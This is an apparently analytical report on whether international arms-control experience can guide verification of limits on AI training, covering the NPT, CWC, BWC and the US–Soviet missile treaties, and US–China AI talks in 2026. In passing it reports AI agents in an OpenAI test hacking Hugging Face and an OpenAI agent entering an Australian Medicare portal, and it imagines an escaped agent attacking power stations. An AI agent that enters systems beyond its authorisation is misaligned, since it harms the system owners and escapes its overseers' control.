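By Baker's count, seven states have pursued nuclear weapons despite having renounced them under the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Of these, only North Korea is known to have the bomb. Outside the treaty, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built nuclear weapons, while Argentina and Brazil did secret enrichment work and then gave it up. The treaty may deserve less credit than this comparison suggests, because some of the states that most wanted a bomb refused to sign.

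Inspections alone did not stop any of the six members that have sought nuclear weapons without success so far. War ended Iraq's programme and an air strike ended Syria's. American pressure stopped South Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying its centrifuge parts. Yugoslavia cancelled its own programme. Iran's case is still open. But inspections made cheating slower and more expensive. Iraq, for instance, spent years on its electromagnets partly because inspectors were counting the uranium it already had. The delay gave other governments time to find secret projects and act against them.

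North Korea is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that sufficiently determined states got the bomb anyway. It kept pursuing the bomb through exposure, a negotiated freeze and threats of war. As a general rule, though, the claim is partly circular, since people tend to call a state determined because it succeeded. Saddam Hussein was surely determined, but he never got the bomb.

How much one successful attempt to cheat matters depends on how dangerous the technology is. Grossi warned in September 2026 that in a world with 18 or 25 nuclear-armed states, somebody would certainly use a bomb. On that view, stopping at nine is a real achievement, because each extra nuclear state adds to the risk. With strong AI, even one successful attempt could be too many. If an AI regime also faced seven attempts to cheat, and they were independent, it would need a better than 99% chance of stopping each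 one to have a 95% chance of stopping them all. The nuclear record for members is six stopped out of seven, counting Iran as stopped so far.

An AI regime would also have less time to respond to a violation. North Korea tested its first bomb 14 years after inspectors caught its false declaration, and Iran still had no known bomb 24 years after the world learned about Natanz. Diplomats had many chances in those years to recover from failure, though they wasted some. A forbidden training run might take a state only a month, and if that state already had the chips when it expelled the inspectors, other governments might have only weeks or months to respond.

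## What do the chemical, biological and US–Soviet treaties add?

Chemical and biological weapons resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do, because ordinary companies use much the same equipment to make pesticides, medicines and vaccines. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon but set up inspections only for chemical weapons, so comparing the two bans gives a rough idea of what inspectors add. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union show how much access two enemies will give each other's inspectors when no neutral agency does the inspecting.

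### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Governments modelled its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), on the IAEA. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

Many poisons have peaceful uses, so the convention bans them by purpose and sorts the most worrying ones into three lists. The first contains sarin and other warfare agents. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as research. The second contains ingredients with limited commercial uses. The third contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies report to their own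 government when they handle more than a set amount, and the government declares the plants to the OPCW. It also declares many other plants that make organic chemicals, since a company might be able to convert them to make weapons. MIRI's bands for training runs similarly get stricter as the danger rises.

Before the pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection each year. At that rate, they would visit each site about once every 20 years on average, though they went to riskier sites more often. American chemical manufacturers helped design these inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve them, which suggests that private industry will not always oppose foreign inspectors.

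Wasil and colleagues explain that a state facing a challenge inspection may get only 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse (although the American law described earlier lets the President refuse). The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, or 31 members, whereas MIRI's two-power council would have to approve each request. But the host can keep OPCW inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. It could therefore have five days from the first notice, which is long enough to wipe the records of a training run but not to hide a large data centre.

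No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) observes that states tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the violator. States probably also hold back because the accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, the accused may retaliate with a request of its own, and an inspection that found nothing would help a guilty state look innocent. After nearly 30 years without a request, the first one would also seem extremely hostile. The paper suggests that an AI treaty should let unusual computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This is a good idea if false alarms are rare, but nobody has shown that they would be.

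Syria is the convention's best-known violator. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let inspectors oversee their removal. His forces still used chlorine, which is on none of the three lists because it is used worldwide to purify water, and in 2017 they used sarin again. These attacks became known through victims, doctors and videos rather than routine inspections, and OPCW teams confirmed them afterwards. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's rights until April 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW thought there might be more than 100 sites to examine, several times as many as Assad had declared.

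The convention still took most of a large stockpile away from a dictator during a civil war, which hardly anyone would have predicted. But the remaining weapons were discovered because he used them on people. A secret training run has no victims until the model does something harmful, so AI inspectors could not count on that kind of evidence.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 187 members but no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Since 1987, members have been supposed to submit annual reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports that arrive. Wasil and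 colleagues counted three full-time staff in the unit that supports the convention.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Its Biopreparat programme, founded in 1973, employed more than 50,000 people behind a civilian front. They produced anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned the programme's real size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992.

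This weakens the hope that whistleblowers will expose secret AI projects. If 50,000 people worked for 16 years before the first major defection, that is one report per 800,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, the imagined secret AI project with 287 staff would have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of exposure in a year. The comparison is rough, since the workforce was not always so large and many employees didn't know what their work was for. But it suggests that the 1% chance per person assumed in that example is far too high for a closed state.

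From 1995 to 2001 diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The US government also feared that inspectors would expose companies' proprietary information, and the drug industry had lobbied against routine visits.

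Both complaints also come up in arguments about inspecting AI companies. Both could be true, even though the first implies that inspectors would see too little and the second that they would see too much. Inspectors might spend their time learning trade secrets in honest companies that had declared everything, while a cheat worked in an ordinary laboratory that no rule required it to declare. Koonin makes nearly the same case against an AI inspectorate.

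Mahley's objection is weaker for AI as long as a leading training run, unlike a bioweapons laboratory, can't fit into one unremarkable building. The trade-secrets objection is stronger for AI because stolen weights are the finished product, while a stolen strain or recipe still has to go through manufacturing and, for a medicine, clinical trials.

Inspections would have made it harder to run Biopreparat, which had 50,000 employees, but they might not have prevented it. The CWC's inspectors did not stop smaller efforts. Britain accused Russia, a member of the convention, of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies.

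### Counting an enemy's missiles

The first Soviet–American limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied entirely on satellites and other distant monitoring because the Soviet Union considered inspections espionage. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, it agreed to let American inspectors live next to one of its missile factories. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

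For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Baker describes a monitored fence that let large objects leave only through a few gates, where inspectors could check them without entering the factory. They looked at, measured or weighed anything big enough to contain a banned missile, and X-rayed it if necessary.

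Inspectors could watch chip factories in much the same way. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make cutting-edge AI chips, so placing 30 resident inspectors at each would require fewer than 600 people. But chips, unlike missiles, are small enough to hide in a pocket, so inspectors would also need access to production records inside the plant.

START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range weapons. Under all three treaties, each side regularly told the other the number, types and locations of its missiles, and inspectors made between 10 and 28 visits a year to check these reports. Under New START, inspectors could choose one missile at a base and count its warheads, which the hosts covered to hide their design. If a tenth of one side's missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten such counts in a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at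 least one of them, and 20 counts over two years an 88% chance. By 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 New START inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

Across the three treaties, Baker finds only one accusation of a serious secret violation. In 2014 the United States said that Russia had tested a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence had to find the evidence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker adds that neither side is widely believed to have attempted the worst kind of cheating, keeping far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed. The inspections may have deterred this, or neither side may have wanted to try.

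### What has replaced New START?

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and nothing binding has replaced it.

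Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. The next day the Kremlin said both countries saw a need for talks as soon as possible, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno calls a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia replies that Britain and France should then be included.

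Little has come of this. In *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, Mironov (2026) quotes Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying in October that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings at international events.

 

On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, describes a pledge of dialogue with no deadline or commitment to a treaty.

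China has little reason to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal, which Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Washington and Moscow still follow some older measures for reducing nuclear risk, and suggests that all three countries could warn one another of missile launches. It also suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach.

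An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same two ways as the nuclear treaties. Russia suspended New START over the war in Ukraine, not over missile numbers, and a crisis over Taiwan could end AI inspections just as suddenly. The United States also lost interest in a two-country deal once a third country began to catch up. Catching up took decades with nuclear weapons, but MIRI estimates that the next closest AI developer might need only a couple of years.

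### What do comparisons of many treaties find?

Baker compared three groups of nuclear agreements: non-proliferation agreements, Soviet–American limits and test bans. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failure, while weaker ones had several. But few states have tried to cheat under the strongest systems, so the evidence is limited. Wasil and colleagues compared the purpose, powers, governance and violations of five arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. Five cases cannot prove that, especially since governments may accept inspectors only when they already intend to comply.

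The Wassenaar Arrangement shows the risk of requiring consensus. Its members coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, and every member must agree to any change. Russia has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. MIRI's two-power council would also decide by consensus.

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keep a database of arms control agreements, which several teams analysed at a two-day event in April 2026. Their results are blog posts rather than finished papers. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments reached 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Some limits, such as those on battleships in the 1920s,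 hardly need inspectors, so the 40% figure is less alarming than it sounds.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. MIRI's draft would be unusual because officials from two countries would inspect everyone. The same team warns that an agency would struggle to hire. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

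Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. START I got 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the BWC 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only 14 points higher on average than the rest. They think political symmetry explains the highest scores better than the danger of the weapons does, because the superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand access. The scores depend on weights they chose, but the explanation is plausible. It is moderately encouraging for a pact between the United States and China, but discouraging for a treaty among many unequal states.

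### Does AI meet the conditions for arms control?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth draw on cases from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether that limit is feasible. States' desire for a limit reflects the weapon's military value and perceived horror. Feasibility depends on clear rules, states' ability to comply, verification and how many states must take part. Scharre and Lamberth wrote about military uses of AI, but the same conditions can be applied to a cap on strong AI.

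Whether states will give up a weapon depends mostly on its military value, which makes strong AI hard to restrict. States gave up blinding lasers easily because they had other ways to disable a soldier. They have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because they have no substitute for them. Governments that hope strong AI will bring them supremacy would also see it as irreplaceable.

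A weapon's horror is hard to judge in advance. Governments did not fully understand poison gas or nuclear weapons until somebody used them. Strong AI is unusual in that it might destroy the country that built it, and a government that believed this would consider it both less valuable and more horrific.

"No gas" is a clear rule, but "no AI" is not, according to the CNAS paper. A cap on training compute is much clearer, but it could fail if developers found another route to strong AI, such as using far more compute when running a model. Gas rules failed in a similar way: in 1899 governments banned shells filled with poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. MIRI's limits on research are partly meant to close such routes.

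Compliance should be fairly easy for a government that wants to comply. Limits on submarines and bombing collapsed because commanders could not follow them in battle, whereas a training cap applies in peacetime, when complicated rules have a better record. Governments can also shut down a large data centre, though they would find it much harder to control thousands of small ones.

CNAS is pessimistic about inspecting software, because a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. It suggests restricting things that are easier to observe, including large-scale compute. Similarly, the INF Treaty banned missiles of certain ranges whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because outsiders could not easily tell the difference.

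The last condition, the number of states, is favourable while only a few countries have leading developers or control the chip supply, but it will get worse as strong AI gets cheaper.

### Is treaty-making too slow for AI?

The usual objection is that AI changes every few months while treaties take many years. The table shows how long the main agreements took from the start of formal talks.

| Treaty | Talks began | In force | Parties | Inspections | How the main violation came to light |
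|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BWC** | 1969 | 1975 | 187 | None | Defectors |
| **CWC** | 1980 | 1997 | 193 | Routine visits; challenge inspections, apparently never used | Victims and videos of attacks in Syria |
| **INF** | 1981 | 1988–2019 | United States, Soviet Union and its successors | Residents at factory gates; yearly visits until 2001 | American intelligence |
| **START I** | 1982 | 1994–2009 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Residents at factory gates; yearly visits | No serious secret violation alleged |
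| **New START** | 2009 | 2011–2026 | United States, Russia | Yearly visits until 2020 | Russia openly refused inspections |

The treaties in the table took almost nine years on average from first talks to entry into force. If talks on AI opened in January 2027, a treaty would take effect in late 2028 at New START's pace, in 2033 at the INF Treaty's and in 2044 at the CWC's. Some forecasters expect AI research to be automated between 2028 and 2033, so only New START's pace would clearly be fast enough. The table leaves out talks that never produced a treaty, such as those on the BWC protocol, so it overstates diplomacy's success.

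However, much of the delay was political. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting that the treaty be linked to American missile defences, and the two sides signed it less than ten months later. Existing institutions can also act quickly. Syria joined the CWC 54 days after the sarin attack near Damascus, by which time inspectors were already at work in the country.

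In these cases, as with the model agreement for nuclear safeguards, most of the technical work was already done. New START's negotiators, for instance, had 15 years of experience with START I inspections. Instruments for inspecting data centres would still need testing even in a crisis, so governments that want the option of a fast AI treaty would have to pay for trial inspections before they agree on any limits.

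Another way to save time is to leave out the states that object. Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the method that produced the ban on cluster munitions, in which supporters set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single state had a veto. They count 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Such a treaty might still discourage the use of a weapon, but it would do little about strong AI if the two leading developers, the United States and China, stayed outside.

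Even a timely treaty would have to keep up with the technology. After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW's members changed their lists of chemicals for the first time, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after 27 months a developer could stay under a fixed compute threshold and still train a model that would have taken about 12 times as much compute at the start. An AI agency would therefore need the power to lower its limits without new negotiations, so governments would have to accept in advance rules they had not seen.

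## How much oversight of AI have governments accepted so far?

By the end of November 2026, no international agreement required a state to declare its AI data centres or training runs to another state, and none let foreign inspectors in. But governments have accepted weaker commitments, a few of which reveal useful information about leading models. The table ranks these commitments roughly by how binding they are and how much they reveal, starting with the strongest.

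| | Is it binding? | Must anyone report to another state? | May anyone inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic laws, such as the EU's AI Act** | Yes, on companies | Not governments, but foreign companies must report to the EU | EU officials may examine models on sale in Europe |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Yes, on states that ratify it | Yes, but only about how they protect people's rights | No |
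| **Testing by national institutes** | No | No, though some institutes work together | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | No | Each side is expected to warn of serious incidents, which neither has publicly defined | No |
| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue** | No | No | No |
| **Summit declarations** | No | No | No |

The order is debatable. Testers at a national institute see far more of a model than anyone would under the Council of Europe convention, but the developer can refuse them access.

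### Laws that make companies report

The EU's AI Act treats a model as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, examine the model and its source code, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Act allows training above the threshold, whereas MIRI would forbid it at a tenth of that size. Grok 4's training run was about 50 times the threshold.

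The EU AI Act comes closest to cross-border oversight, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. But it applies only to developers that offer their models in Europe, and it exempts military and national security systems. It therefore doesn't cover secret government projects, which inspectors would most need to find.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials since January 2026, usually within 15 days. China makes companies register many public AI services and pass a security assessment. None of these laws requires American, Chinese and European officials to share what they learn with one another.

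### A treaty on rights and tests by consent

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that day. States that ratify it must report to the other parties within two years, and periodically after that, on what they have done to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful AI. Nothing else in the table requires states to report to each other. But the reports are about laws and policies. The treaty also excludes defence, mostly excludes systems still in development and lets states exempt national security work, so a government could train strong AI in secret and still file an honest report.

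National testing institutes examine the models themselves. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the EU formed a network to share testing methods. The network included the United States, Japan, Kenya and Australia, but not China. The joint British and American tests of 2024 depended on voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company could have refused further access. These tests give officials some practice at examining models, which any future inspectorate would need, but none at searching for undeclared models.

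### Declarations and UN bodies

Governments have readily signed summit declarations on AI when the texts required little of them. None of the four texts described here requires anyone to report anything. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a more detailed ministerial statement, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February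 2026.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which deals with military AI. The panel's 40 experts assess published evidence and write an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot demand information from a government or a company. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others exchange views. Its first two sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

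The panel has no powers, but it can still draw attention to a danger. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), it warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in presenting the week's events at the UN as support for strict controls.

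### What have the United States and China agreed?

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They made no concrete decisions and issued no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Brookings, an American think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

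Trump revived the idea. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (People's Daily, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials first discussed the subject during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

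Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of the eight. The two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same arrangements but calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents".

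The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for AI that surpasses humans, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The unclear definition makes little practical difference while the two governments are only talking, but it could be a serious problem in a binding agreement, because either government could claim that an awkward incident fell outside it.

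The bigger gap is that neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he also discussed how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026).

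An incident channel could still be useful. If an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese power stations, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate American attack. But each government would choose what to disclose, so the channel wouldn't show whether either was hiding a dangerous project.

Trump has rejected anything more open. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and adds, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He puts the American lead at one to two years, whereas MIRI and the Institute for Progress estimate about half a year. If he believes his own figure, he'll think the United States would lose more from inspections than those researchers would expect.

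The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the two sides met as planned.

### The unwritten understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

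Bessent was more specific in a television interview that day, but he described the understanding in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the second would let a person start the operation and leave the drones to choose targets.

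No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. By 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear rules set out which decisions humans must make.

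Even a precise written version would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell from a missile launch whether an officer considered it or simply approved a computer's recommendation. The understanding goes further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is a promise about how armed forces will use AI, and even a written version would leave both countries free to train any model they liked, however strong.

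### Would Australia have heard sooner?

Existing arrangements do little when AI causes trouble across a border, as an incident in 2026 shows. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can act online with little supervision, entered an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of it in August, but the Australian government did not hear until 10 September. OpenAI's agents also entered several American government websites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

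OpenAI took between one and three months to find out, depending on the exact days in June and August, and Australia heard 10 to 40 days after that. The whole delay was at least 72 days, in which a cluster of a thousand H100s could complete two training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

None of the international commitments in the table would clearly have shortened the delay. Australia and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the network of testing institutes, but neither arrangement includes a duty to report incidents. The US–China channel is only for those two countries. If the AI Act had required OpenAI to report the intrusion, the company would have told EU authorities rather than the Australian government. California's law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury.

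Governments already have a rule for reporting nuclear accidents. In April 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident two days after it happened, and only after Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. By September governments had written a convention that obliges a state to notify at once any country that a nuclear accident on its territory might affect. A similar rule for AI would demand much less of governments than caps or inspections would, and they could write it without settling the arguments about either.

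But a duty to notify would have removed only the second part of Australia's wait, because nobody can report an intrusion they haven't noticed. In the Medicare case OpenAI had the information, so besides a promise between governments, there would have had to be a domestic law making OpenAI tell Washington promptly. Aguirre reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the UN Security Council on 23 September that they wanted better disclosure of incidents. If they meant it, companies may not strongly resist such a law.

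### What do governments say they want?

American statements sound like a flat refusal of international oversight. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Stan reports that after the September agreement, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

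Yet Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His administration seems to object mainly to institutions that would let many other countries restrict the United States, and it seems more open to a deal with China alone. If so, MIRI's two-power council would suit it better than an international agency. But Trump has ruled out the slowdown and openness that MIRI's draft requires.

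China says it wants global governance of AI. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role, and in November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, which could set rules and make AI a "public good" (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). In July 2026 he encouraged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

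Little of this resembles arms control. As reported, Xi's proposals include no cap on training and no inspectors, and publishing the weights of more capable models would speed up the proliferation that an oversight regime is meant to stop. China mostly promotes wider access, which partly undercuts Dodge and Hochberg's claim that it favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Promoting access is understandable for a country that is behind, because a freeze would keep it behind.

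Judging by its AI Act, the EU accepts that companies will build very capable models, and wants those that sell in Europe to test them and answer to a regulator. No government has yet granted another government the rights over companies that the Act gives the European Commission, so European officials may gain experience that an international inspectorate could use. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for stronger controls at the UN in September.

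Countries without leading developers have less to give up and little say over the companies that could harm them. On 21 September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that people must keep control of AI, which is also what Xi says he wants. The declaration may add to the pressure on the US and China, but Aguirre thinks such appeals are not enough. He wants every country to license developers and keep those that don't meet basic safety requirements out of its market. Many poorer countries might be reluctant to exclude any developer, because they worry more about being left without AI than about where it is built.

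## How could reluctant states be brought in or held back?

Governments that fear being left without AI might accept oversight in return for reliable access to it, but those that hope to lead would want much more, and some might refuse any offer. Researchers and officials have suggested ways to deal with both groups, from sharing chips to threatening sabotage.

### Offering chips and AI

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a bargain called "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. They could do this because few countries supply AI chips.

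The offer of advanced chips would appeal most to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which want data centres but can't make the chips themselves. China makes some of its own and would probably want more than a promise of supplies.

The American government came close to making such an offer in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that 18 allies could buy unlimited chips, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries would each get a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and up to twice as much if their governments made satisfactory security commitments. Even the basic quota would have been enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about 290 days. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, complaining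 that it gave dozens of countries second-tier status, so nobody knows what commitments governments would have made to get the larger quotas.

Chips are also a weaker inducement if the supplier might stop sending them. Suppose a supply of chips is worth 10 a year to a country for ten years, but at the start of each year, including the first, there is a 10% chance that the supplier cuts it off for good. The offer is then worth about 59 on average instead of 100, and the supplier would have to offer about 70% more to make up for the risk.

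Long contracts and several independent suppliers would reduce the risk that a country in the agreement loses its supply of chips. However, a supplier has to worry that the country will take the chips, leave the agreement and train whatever it likes. The supplier therefore wants to be able to switch the chips off, even though the buyer wants chips that nobody can switch off.

### Offering a share of the project

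*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that several governments should own both the AI and the switch. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress. The plan follows the model of Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their place in the chip supply chain. Members would ban all leading-edge AI training outside the project.

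| Who holds equity | Share |
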